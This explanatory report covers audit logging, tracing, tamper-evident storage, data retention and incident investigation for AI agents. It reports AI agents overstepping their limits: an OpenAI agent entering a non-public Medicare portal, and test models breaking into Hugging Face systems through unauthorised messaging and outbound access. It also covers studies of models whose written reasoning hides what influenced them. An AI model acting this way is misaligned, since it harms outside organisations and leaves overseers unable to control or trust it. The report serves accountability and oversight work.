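| Retailer for which the agent acted | Who asked for the work? | With thirty retailers using the agent, the provider can't tell from the log whose money it paid |
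| Inputs to the refund request | What did the agent ask the tool to do? | The log shows an €80 payment but not the false claim of damage, so the payment code looks equally suspect |
| Reply from the order database | What came back? | The database may already have listed the kettle as damaged |
| Rule that allowed the payment | Who or what approved it? | An employee may have approved the refund |
| Version of the refund policy | Which instructions applied? | The agent may have followed an older policy correctly |
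| Version of the model | Which model made the request? | The provider can't tell whether a recent model update introduced the mistake |
| Payment number | Which payment resulted? | Two €80 refunds on the same morning are hard to tell apart in the retailer's accounts |

The version fields take up almost no space, and they let the provider find every payment that the same model made under policy 7 with "damaged" as the reason and compare each with the customer's email. Without these fields, the provider can correct this customer's refund but can't easily tell how many others it should check.

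The software should log blocked actions too. If the payment code rejected three refund requests for €250 before the agent requested €199, a log of successful payments would show only one ordinary refund.

### Joining the records of three companies

The provider's log covers the agent's side of the task. The retailer's accounts show the payment, and the courier firm's records show the booking and the driver's note that nobody was at home. Someone has to combine all three sets of records to establish that the customer received the money and kept the kettle.

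The provider's software puts the trace identifier, T-48151, in the payment reference and in the request to the courier's website. If both companies store the number, an investigator can ask each for its records under T-48151 and put them in order. Each event also needs its own number and, if another event triggered it, the number of that event, usually called its parent. For example, if event 6 triggered event 7, the record of event 7 would list event 6 as its parent. The parent numbers show which confirmation belongs to which request, even if the agent works on several bookings at once or the companies' clocks are out of sync.

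Matching by time alone would be much less reliable. If the courier firm's clock may be two minutes fast or slow, the investigator has to search a four-minute window. The refund agent handles about 0.93 tasks a minute for one retailer, so the window contains about four tasks, or 111 if thirty retailers use the agent. The customer's address would narrow the search, but then the companies would have to exchange personal data just to find the right record.

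An investigator can also check separate records against each other. If the provider's log shows one courier booking and the courier firm's shows two, the agent's software may have sent the form again after a slow response without recording the second submission. The provider couldn't discover this from its own log.

In 2020, the web standards body W3C adopted Trace Context, a standard for passing such numbers along. It defines a request header that contains a trace identifier and the number of the step that sent the request. But no one has to store the header, and the standard lets a site start a new trace for outside requests, which it may do for security. A provider should therefore also put its task number in a field that the courier firm keeps anyway, such as the customer reference on the booking form.

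#### When another company's agent takes over

A handover to another company's agent can break the link even if everyone keeps good logs. Suppose the refund agent passes the collection to a booking agent from a different company. That agent gives the job a new number, combines it with nineteen other collections in the same street, and sends the courier firm one order. The courier firm's record contains the booking company's number, which appears nowhere in the small company's log. Even if the booking agent passed on the number it received, a single field couldn't hold the numbers of all twenty tasks.

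The booking company could supply the missing link, but it may not be contractually obliged to. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, notes that when one organisation's agent calls another's, the two organisations generally have no prior agreement about that interaction. The organisation receiving the request has to judge authority that someone else issued. The draft adds that existing access tokens typically don't let outsiders verify that each step only narrowed the authority of the step before. The courier firm could therefore have an unbroken trail of numbers and still not know whether the booking agent was allowed to order an express van.

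A trace identifier also doesn't prove who used it. Any company that sees T-48151 can attach it to an unrelated booking, by mistake or to shift the blame. An investigator can use the number to find records, but needs signatures and the other parties' records to establish which are genuine.

### The AUDIT proposal

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. To get her money back, she needs to know which of the three agents went wrong, but ordinary logs might show only that a purchase took place.

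Kühlewind and Birkholz want each party to record its own part of a task in a common structure, using four types of record:

- An interaction record contains what a person asked for, approved or refused, or what agents said to each other. The customer's email would go here.
- An action record describes what reached a tool or service, such as the €80 refund request.
- A delegation record shows who gave authority to whom and within what limits. It might state that the booking agent may order one pick-up before Friday evening.
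- An authorization transition record captures a change in permissions, such as an operations manager raising the refund limit from €100 to €200.

All four carry a trace identifier and the number of the preceding event. A request to another company would also list the parties that had passed the task along. According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, W3C Trace Context could serve as a basis, but it would need extensions to cover identity, delegation and permissions. In the booking example, the courier firm would then receive the small company's trace identifier and evidence of the handover.

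This would solve the problem of lost numbers if everyone took part. The design doesn't help if a service refuses to record what happened or all the parties collude. It also creates a privacy problem, because the list shows each company who handled the task before it. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the list with a meaningless code at a company's boundary. An investigator would then have to ask that company to translate the code, which brings back some of the dependence the design was meant to remove. Flanagan suspects that deciding what information to convey will be at least as hard as developing the mechanisms.

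In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked the IETF for a session that would lead to a working group, and estimated that about 100 people would attend. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. A new version of the architecture draft followed in September, and the topic got a session at the San Francisco meeting in November. The 90-minute agenda ruled out presentations of specific solutions and set aside 30 minutes for an open discussion of what a working group should cover.

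The September draft was an individual submission with no formal standing, and its field names were placeholders. A provider can't yet claim to comply with AUDIT, but it can adopt the four types of record internally. Doing so takes little work and would make a later change of format easier.

### Formats that exist today

Most engineers who build agents already collect telemetry, technical data about how software runs. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source project, organises this data into traces made up of timed steps. Each step has its own number and its parent step's number. The project's conventions for generative AI add standard names for details such as the model requested, the model that responded and the tool called. With these names, the provider can change its logging software without rewriting every search.

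Telemetry developed mainly to help engineers find slow or faulty software, and its usual settings suit that purpose. The generative AI conventions make it optional to record prompts, replies and tool inputs, because these may be sensitive. If the refund agent's provider left those options off, its log would show that the refund tool ran for two seconds, but not that the agent had called the kettle damaged. Many companies also store only a sample of their traces to save money. If the provider kept one in ten, there would be a 90% chance that it had no record of this refund. It would have records of about 27 of the 267 wrong refunds from the earlier policy error, which might be enough to find the fault but not to identify every affected customer. A provider can use OpenTelemetry for its log, but it should record the contents of consequential steps and keep every trace that involves a payment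 or booking.

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, October 2026) goes further by proposing a format that connects an agent's work to its outcome. Each session, meaning one run or conversation, has its own log, and a signed statement is added once the whole process is complete. The statement names the outcome, lists the sessions that affected it and includes a digest of each session log, so that later changes to a log can be detected. Kainan and Hershman designed the format mainly for agents that write software, but they also mention a support case with a ticket number as a possible process. If a customer wrote on Monday and sent a photograph on Tuesday, one statement could cover both sessions.

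The format's compulsory fields are less suitable for the refund agent. Each session log must name the software in which the agent runs and list the events with their times. The statement must name an accountable owner and the result. But the model, tools, policies and human reviewers are optional, so the provider could produce a valid statement about the kettle that didn't show which refund policy applied. The provider should treat those optional fields as compulsory. The format does usefully separate the model that the software requested from the exact version that responded.

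Another difference is that a company can hold back a piece of software until somebody has checked the statement, whereas the customer already has her €80 by the time the statement about the kettle exists. For refunds, the format would therefore help more with later investigation than with prevention. Kainan and Hershman also stress that a valid signature doesn't show that a statement is complete or true, and they don't report that the system has been put into operation. They work for JFrog, which sells registries for storing software, and their design places the logs and statements in a registry.

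### Whether to keep the model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. Kainan and Hershman include it in the session log, and Kühlewind and Birkholz allow for it where the model exposes it. In the kettle case, the reasoning might read: "Parcel arrived damaged, price below €100, so policy 7 allows an immediate refund." An investigator reading this would suspect that the model had treated damage to the box as damage to the kettle. Reasoning can also reveal problems that have not yet caused any loss, such as a model that considers a forbidden payment and then rejects it.

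But the written reasoning can leave out what actually influenced the model. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added a remark to test questions, written as if by the user, that suggested a wrong answer. This lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, yet the model's explanations almost never mentioned the remark and gave other reasons for the suggested answer. Similarly, if a customer wrote that she was sure she was owed a refund immediately, a refund agent might pay because of her insistence but cite the policy as the reason.

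Models trained to reason at length did better but were still unreliable. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with hints to the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages don't apply to today's agents. But a provider that wants to rely on its own model's reasoning would have to run a similar test, because it can't tell from a plausible explanation whether anything is missing.

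Some model providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or no reasoning. A summary can introduce errors of its own, so the log should record whether the text is the original or a summary.

It makes sense to keep the model's reasoning for consequential actions, such as refunds, in a separate field marked as the model's own account. An investigator can use this reasoning to decide what to look for, but shouldn't treat it as proof of what caused the action. The reasoning may also repeat personal details from the email, so it needs the same protection as the email.

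A log records events but does not by itself explain a decision. The kettle log shows that the model had read about a crushed box when it requested a refund for damage, but not that the sentence about the box caused the request. To find out, the provider can rerun the agent with and without the sentence, using a simulated payment interface and the same versions and order data. If the agent pays early in 30 of 50 runs with the sentence and in none of 50 without it, the sentence almost certainly matters. The provider can do this only if it logged the exact email, the replies from the tools and every version number, and if the model provider still offers that version of the model.

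## Storing logs securely, privately and long enough

The log of the kettle refund is useful only if it still exists when someone needs it and nobody has altered it. The small company has a motive to alter it, because the false claim of damage shows that its agent made the mistake. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such a change, though it can't prevent one.

### Linking entries in a hash chain

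A hash function computes the digest, or fingerprint, of any piece of data. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it. In a toy version, it could multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the refund in euros and keep the last two digits. Starting from 0, three refunds give:

| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
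| 1 | €80 | 7 × 0 + 80 = 80 | 80 |
| 2 | €45 | 7 × 80 + 45 = 605 | 05 |
| 3 | €120 | 7 × 5 + 120 = 155 | 55 |

Suppose an employee changes the first refund to €30 to hide an overpayment. Anyone who recalculates the first fingerprint then gets 30 instead of 80. If the employee corrects that fingerprint too, the second one no longer fits, because 7 × 30 + 45 = 255, which gives 55. He has to redo every later entry, which changes the final fingerprint from 55 to 05.

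The toy function gives refunds of €80 and €180 the same fingerprint, so someone could easily change one to the other without being detected. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same fingerprint.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A chain alone exposed the edits and deletions at nine of the positions. It missed those at the last event, because no later event depended on it. The complete system took about 48 microseconds per event, so the 25 events of a typical refund task would take about a millisecond.

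### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

An outsider can't easily check a single entry in a chain. To connect the kettle's courier booking to December's final fingerprint, the small company would have to hand over every later entry, nearly a million events about other customers.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. With four entries A, B, C and D, the software computes a fingerprint for each. It then hashes the fingerprints of A and B together, does the same for C and D, and combines the two results into a fingerprint called the root. To prove that C is in the log, the company supplies C, the fingerprint of D and the combined fingerprint of A and B. The courier firm recomputes the root from these and compares it with the root it received earlier.

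Each doubling of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof. The refund agent produces 40,000 × 25 = 1,000,000 events a month. That is just under 2²⁰ (1,048,576), so 20 fingerprints are enough to prove any one event. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. The refund agent would take more than six years to produce that many events.

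A provider can combine chains and trees. Bindschaedler and colleagues chain the events, build a tree for every hundred, and link each tree's root to the previous root. In their tests, this also exposed changes to the last event.

### Keeping a fingerprint outside the company

In those tests, the intruder left the rest of the log unchanged. Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint, and anyone who never saw 55 would have no reason to doubt 05 as the final one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, notes that such a rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log with a fingerprint held elsewhere. An append-only log run by the same company doesn't solve this, because outsiders would still have to trust the operator, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out.

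The company should therefore send the latest root to an outside party at regular intervals. If it does so every hour, the root sent at 11:00 on 2 December covers the kettle refund, which the agent paid at 10:14. Nobody has a reason to alter that entry until two days later, when the driver finds the customer out. By then, an altered entry would no longer match the root held by the outside party. An intruder can still rewrite entries made since the last root was sent, so sending it hourly protects more entries than sending it nightly.

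The company could use several kinds of outside party:

- **The retailer.** An automatic email is enough. This protects the retailer, but the courier firm might suspect the two companies of working together.
- **A timestamp authority.** This service signs the root together with the time, so anyone who trusts the service can check both.
- **A transparency log.** This is a public, append-only list. IETF's *RFC 9162* describes one for website certificates, with proofs that an entry is present and that a newer version of the list still contains the older one.
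- **A public blockchain.** Two companies that never agreed on a trusted service can both check it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues built the blockchain version. They estimate that recording a root for every hundred events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network that runs on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. For the refund agent, that is $23 a month on the low-cost network or almost $69,000 on Ethereum. Recording a root every hour instead would cut the $23 to less than $2. The researchers did not test the alternatives, but they accept that a timestamp authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties already agree on whom to trust. The refund agent's provider could reasonably send hourly roots to the retailer and a timestamp authority.

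An outside root also makes it risky to keep two versions of a log, one for the retailer and one for a regulator, because only one can match the root. But the root can't restore a lost log, so the company needs a second copy of the log in an account where neither the agent nor its maintainers can delete anything.

### Missing and false entries

The chain and the tree are both still valid if the agent pays a refund that the software never records, or if the company records a false reason for the refund from the start. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports an experiment in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log revealed none of them, whereas a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

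The remedy is to compare the log with a record kept by someone else. The refund agent's provider can check its log against the payment company's statement, looking for payments without an entry and entries without a payment. In Zhao's hypothetical example, an agent's signed log passes every check and shows three emails, but the mail server shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, someone may have removed the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The refund agent should therefore have a payment login that nobody else uses, so that the provider can at least rule out the last explanation.

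Zhao also shows that disproving a claim about an agent is easier than supporting it. One unlogged refund disproves the claim that the log contains every refund. To support that claim, the provider needs an outside record that would have revealed any missing refund.

Even a complete outside record covers only what the outside party received. The payment company has a record that the customer got €80, and the retailer's mailbox contains her complaint about the colour, but the agent's stated reason for the refund, "damaged", may exist only on the small company's server. If the software includes the reason in the payment reference, the payment company will store that too.

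For future work, Bindschaedler and colleagues also suggest special hardware that could let outsiders verify that the software through which all actions pass is an unmodified, published version. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but an attacker could still obtain the hardware's keys.

### How much space the log needs

The refund agent's million monthly events take up 2 gigabytes at 2 kilobytes per event. If the software saves full web pages and screenshots, an event might average 500 kilobytes, and the monthly total would be 500 gigabytes.

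| What the provider keeps | One month | Six months | Storage bill with six months on file, at an assumed €0.02 per gigabyte a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of every event | 2 GB | 12 GB | €0.24 a month |
| Text, plus one screenshot of each courier booking | 22 GB | 132 GB | €2.64 a month |
| Full pages and screenshots for every event | 500 GB | 3 TB | €60 a month |

With thirty retailers, the last row rises to 90 terabytes and €1,800 a month. Searching and protecting that much material would probably cost more than storing it. The text log is cheap enough to keep in full, and keeping only a sample would leave most disputed refunds without a record.

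Summaries save space but can preserve the agent's mistake. If a model had summarised the kettle email as "customer reports damage", an investigator would conclude that the agent had applied the policy correctly. The provider should therefore keep the original text whenever the agent pays, books or sends something.

It is better to save storage space on screenshots. The software can keep a screenshot of the completed courier form, because a changed page layout may put the house number in the wrong field, and skip screenshots of order look-ups. Alternatively, since nobody knows at the time which tasks will cause trouble, it could keep every screenshot for a month and then delete those from tasks that nobody has questioned. The software needs to store long documents that many tasks share, such as the refund policy, only once per version, with that version's fingerprint in each task's log.

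### The six-month minimum in the AI Act

Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act require companies to keep the automatically generated logs of high-risk systems for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to providers, and Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, applies to deployers. Banks and other financial institutions that fall under EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

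For the recruitment agent, both articles take effect in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules. They will bind that agent's provider and the employers that use it, but nobody connected with the refund agent.

Each company has to keep only the logs under its control. If the recruitment agent runs on its provider's servers, the provider controls most of the logs, and the employer controls whatever it has exported. If the employer runs the agent on its own servers, the employer has most of the duty. A provider that rents storage from a cloud company probably still controls the logs, because it decides when to delete them. An employer's contract should give it the right to export the logs, since it may need them after the provider has closed down.

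Six months can be too short for the system's purpose. For example, the recruitment agent's drift towards applicants from certain universities appeared only after six months. A provider that deleted each log entry on the first permitted day would lose the earliest evidence just as the problem became visible.

#### The proviso for data protection law

The six-month minimum applies unless EU or national law, particularly EU data protection law, provides otherwise. The amended Act, in the version published by Osborne Clarke, also states that it does not affect the GDPR, which allows companies to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it.

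The safer reading of the proviso is that a provider must keep the log for six months but leave out personal details that serve no purpose in it, such as an applicant's photograph. Reading it as permission to delete whole logs early for privacy's sake is weak, because almost every log of a recruitment agent contains personal data, so the six-month rule would rarely apply. The GDPR's general principles set no number of months, and the GDPR allows a company to keep data that another law obliges it to keep. A more specific law that requires earlier deletion of certain data would take precedence.

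The AI Act sets no minimum storage period for the refund agent's logs, so the retailer has to justify the period it chooses under the GDPR and write it into its contract with the small company.

### Keeping logs longer without keeping everything

Longer storage helps because damage is often discovered late. If the retailer's accountants review refunds once a year and errors occur evenly through the year, half the errors will be more than six months old at the review. Real incidents have also taken months to discover.

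Longer storage also makes a data theft worse. After six months, the log contains about 240,000 customer emails, and after two years about 960,000. Some will mention illnesses, family disputes or the dates when a house is empty.

The provider can reduce this conflict by keeping event records longer than the emails. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow for this by storing short event records, which carry the fingerprints, separately from the encrypted contents. The provider can also replace customers' names in the records with codes and store the list that links codes to names elsewhere. The GDPR still treats such records as personal data, because someone can trace the codes back to names, but a thief who gets only the records learns much less.

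#### Deleting an email without breaking the chain

Removing an old entry from a hash chain looks exactly like tampering. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by keeping expired entries, erasing only their encrypted contents and recording each erasure in the log. The fingerprints still match, so an investigator can confirm that the agent paid €80 on 2 December even though nobody can read the customer's email any more.

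Destroying the encryption key also makes any backup copies unreadable. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, each event has its own key, so an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't open the rest. But the software derives those keys from a shared key for the whole batch. Anyone who obtains the shared key can open every event in the batch, and an event stays readable after its own key is deleted if the software can recompute that key. For the refund agent, creating a random key for each task would be simpler. A month's keys would take up little more than a megabyte, and the company could erase one customer's task without affecting anyone else's.

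Fingerprints can leak information too. Someone who has the fingerprint of a five-digit order number can try all 100,000 possibilities instantly. The software should therefore add a random value before computing the fingerprint, and delete that value when it deletes the key. Even then, the remaining times and amounts may identify a person. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys always satisfies the GDPR.

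The fingerprints sent outside the company need similar care. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that registering even a fingerprint reveals when an interaction took place. Registering one root for a whole hour of tasks doesn't reveal this about any particular customer.

#### A schedule for the refund agent

| Age of the record | What the provider keeps | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Everything, including screenshots | Customers and courier firms are likely to report most problems by then |
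| Up to 13 months | Event records, plus the emails and tool replies of tasks with a payment or booking | Covers the retailer's yearly review, with a month to investigate |
| Up to 3 years | Event records with codes instead of names and no message text | Shows patterns, such as every refund under policy 7, while claims are still possible |
| After that | Roots and monthly totals | Contains nothing about individual customers |

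The three-year limit is an assumption, because the time allowed for bringing claims differs between countries. The recruitment agent's provider could use a similar schedule, but it would have to wait at least six months before thinning out the logs the Act requires.

Scheduled deletion has to stop for logs related to an incident. If deletion runs every night, the first employee who hears of a possible loss should be able to place a hold on the affected tasks before anyone knows what went wrong. A hold for the 267 refunds from the earlier policy error would cover about 6,700 events, or 13 megabytes of text, so there is no need to freeze the whole log. Each hold should have an owner and a review date so that logs aren't kept indefinitely because someone forgot to lift it.

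### Who may read the logs

Each reader needs a different part of the log.

| Reader | What they should see | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's engineers | Event records, and message text only for a named case | The provider's own rules |
| The retailer | All records of its own tasks, but not those of the other 29 retailers | Contract and GDPR |
| The customer | Her own data, including her email and the refund | GDPR |
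| The courier firm | Entries about its own bookings | Agreement, or a court order |
| A regulator | What its investigation requires | GDPR now; the AI Act for high-risk systems from December 2027 |
| A court | What it orders the company to disclose | National procedural law |

Of the people who can read the logs, staff have the most opportunity to misuse them. The software should send its list of who opened what to a separate store, so that no one person can both read customers' emails and delete the record of having read them. The agent should have no access to stored logs, because a prompt injection could make it reveal other customers' complaints. Kainan and Hershman also recommend denying agents access to session logs.

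The customer can ask the retailer for a copy of her personal data, but that doesn't entitle her to the agent's full instructions or other people's records. The courier firm has no such right, because the GDPR gives access rights only to people. The small company can still show the firm the two entries about the kettle booking, with 20 fingerprints for each to prove that they belong to the log. Providers should promise this kind of access to anyone their agent deals with, since it exposes no other customer's data and may settle a dispute without a lawyer.

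Article 21 will require providers of high-risk systems to give a competent authority access to the logs they control on a reasoned request, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under the amendments of July 2026, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary (European Parliament and Council). An equality authority that suspects the recruitment agent of age discrimination could therefore get evidence that a rejected applicant can't demand herself.

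Courts can order disclosure under national rules, which vary widely. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, gives manufacturers another reason to keep good logs. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive covers injury and damage to people's private property or data, so it would not help the retailer recover a wrongly paid €80. The retailer's access to the log in that dispute depends mainly on its contract with the small company.

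## Using the records when an agent causes harm

Suppose the courier firm's manager writes to the small company on a Monday about 40 weekend bookings. Drivers went to all 40 addresses, and every customer said there was nothing to collect. The company has to preserve its records, check whether its agent made the bookings, reconstruct what happened, find the cause, warn everyone affected, and report to any authority that requires it. It often has to send the warnings and reports before anyone knows the cause.

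### From the complaint to a sequence of events

The employee who reads the complaint should place a hold on the logs of the 40 tasks and cut off the agent's access to courier websites, though refunds can continue. She should also save the instructions, refund policy, permissions and memory that were in force. If an engineer rewrites the instructions before they are saved, the bookings may stop, but nobody will be able to reproduce them. Article 73 of the AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to inform the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

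Each booking's signature and task number show whether it came from the company's agent. If these are missing, the company can compare the booking's time and address with its own log. If it finds no match, the agent may still have acted through a route that the software didn't record, so the company should tell the courier firm which records it searched.

Next, the company combines its own records with those of the retailer and the courier firm. In all 40 tasks, a customer reported a damaged item worth less than €100. The agent paid the customer and told them to keep the item, as the retailer's new policy allows, but then booked a courier anyway. The limit of two bookings per return never took effect because each return had only one.

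A company that wants an AI model to help search its logs should check beforehand that the model will accept them. Hugging Face had this problem after the July breach, when AI safety guardrails hindered its investigation, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026).

### Finding the cause

In 2025, Ezell and colleagues proposed a framework that borrows from aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to the final mistake. The framework sorts the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups.

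**System factors**, such as the training data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding, stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. A single factor can cause a whole class of incidents. It can also be hard to find. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial.

**Contextual factors** are specific to the situation: how someone defined the task, which tools were available and what information the agent received. For example, a support agent may tailor its advice well to each customer until a request limit blocks its access to their order histories.

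**Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. The agent may have overlooked something (observation), misjudged its significance (understanding), chosen badly (decision-making) or chosen well but carried out the choice incorrectly (action execution). Ezell and colleagues use these terms to classify behaviour and don't assume that agents think as people do.

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from factors in the other two groups. A finding that the model made a mistake is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't identify what to change.

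The three groups of causes require different evidence. User prompts, outside texts and information about tools help to test for contextual causes. The system prompt, change logs and scaffolding records help to test for system causes. The model's responses, actions and written reasoning can bear on all three groups and are the main evidence of cognitive errors.

For the 40 bookings, the company's investigation might look like this:

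| Possible cause | Group | Record that tests it | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' emails contained hidden instructions | Contextual: information | Full text of the 40 emails | No instructions |
| The order database wrongly listed items for collection | Contextual: information | Replies from the database | Entries correct |
| The courier's website returned an error and the software sent the form again | Contextual: tools | Tool errors and event numbers | One submission per task |
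| A new model version behaved differently | System: training | Model version in each task | Same version as the week before |
| The agent's instructions contradicted the new policy | System: system prompt | Change log for both texts | Instructions still required a collection for every return |
| The agent followed both rules despite the conflict | Cognitive: decision-making | Actions, reasoning and a rerun | No bookings once the old sentence is gone |

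The agent erred because of the contradiction, and the change log shows that this arose when the retailer changed its policy on Friday without telling the provider. The provider can delete the old sentence and have its code reject a booking when the customer may keep the goods. The retailer can announce policy changes in advance.

The provider should then search for the same sequence in the rest of its log. Suppose it finds 112 such bookings, of which 72 went to two other courier firms that also lost money but haven't complained.

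The framework helps investigators list possible causes and the evidence for each, but it doesn't measure how much each cause contributed. When it is unclear whether a factor belongs to the system or its context, Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to choose the category that best helps them find a remedy. Public databases of AI incidents rarely allow this kind of analysis, because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions that usually leave out prompts, reasoning and tool records.

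### Warning the people affected

The small company should phone all three courier firms on Monday, before it finishes its tests. It can already tell each firm which bookings are suspect, that it has stopped making new ones, and that it doesn't yet know the cause. It should then send a written notice with the booking numbers, the times and their time zone, a reference number and the name of someone who can answer questions.

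Early notices are sometimes wrong. If the company mistakenly reports a booking that a customer wanted, the courier firm may cancel a genuine pick-up. The company can limit this risk by separating confirmed bookings from suspected ones. But each day the company stays silent, the courier firm may send out more drivers unnecessarily. Two incidents in 2026 show how long such silences can last and what causes them.

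### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's Medicare health scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had been tasked with researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian body, it entered the portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. EconoTimes reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

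Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the incident when it happened. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the mailbox. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that they confirmed the weakness on 15 September and that the agency informed the Australian Cyber Security Centre the same day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

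Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) uses the most common count of the delay, which runs from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. In Australian time, the delay was 83 days.

OpenAI and the Australian government agree there is no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. They have differed over whether it changed anything on the server. Albanese said that it wrote files there, which investigators were still examining in late September. Novaknown found no confirmation of this in OpenAI's published account, which mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names. But in an email of 10 September, as quoted by Information Age, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had created a small test file and read it back. It is therefore unclear whether it wrote anything more. The agency's server records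 would be better evidence than OpenAI's log, because they could reveal a file that the log had missed.

In October, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had given notice late because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. OpenAI had already apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

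### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test to measure what the models could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI sells a version of that model.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and the shorter account in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

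| Date | Who noticed what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent taking part in unauthorised messaging, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not grasp the significance of the messaging |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and staff traced it to a cyber test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
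| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service, and staff found that agents had compromised it | OpenAI took the service offline and saved its storage; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the intruder | It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | Neither company made the connection |
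| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among saved files and contacted the company | The two companies matched their records |

The match depended on records from both companies. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found, because its investigators knew the intruder had taken them. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI had identified separately. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

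According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, the first from 9 July. Both companies therefore had extensive records. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### Which duty would have shortened each delay

| Delay | Length | What would have shortened it | What would have made little difference |
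|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare: from entry to discovery | Up to 55 days | Reviewing agents' actions as they occurred | More detailed logs |
| Medicare: from discovery to notice | At least 29 days | A deadline for telling those affected | Logs or identifiers |
| Medicare: from email to first reading | Almost 36 hours | A phone call to the agency's security staff | Risk assessment of the agent |
| Hugging Face: from first warning to the halt on 19 July | About 54 days | A rule for when to stop a test, and one person who sees all the warnings | Identifiers |
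| Hugging Face: from disclosure to attribution | 4 days | A contact point for suspicious activity, or a comparison of evidence on 17 July | Signatures on authorised traffic |

Better risk assessment would probably have helped most at Hugging Face. OpenAI's report lists unauthorised outbound network activity among the dangers its controls were meant to address, but OpenAI had not firmly tied warning signs to a decision to stop. If the test plan had required a halt whenever agents communicated outside their permitted channels, staff would have had a reason to stop the test on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems. They might still have resumed too early, as they did in July.

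Identification would have helped less, since escaped agents may not label their traffic. But with a published address for questions about suspicious activity, Hugging Face could have sent OpenAI the server's name as soon as its investigators found it. OpenAI would still have had to search its own records, because it didn't know on 17 July that its agents were involved.

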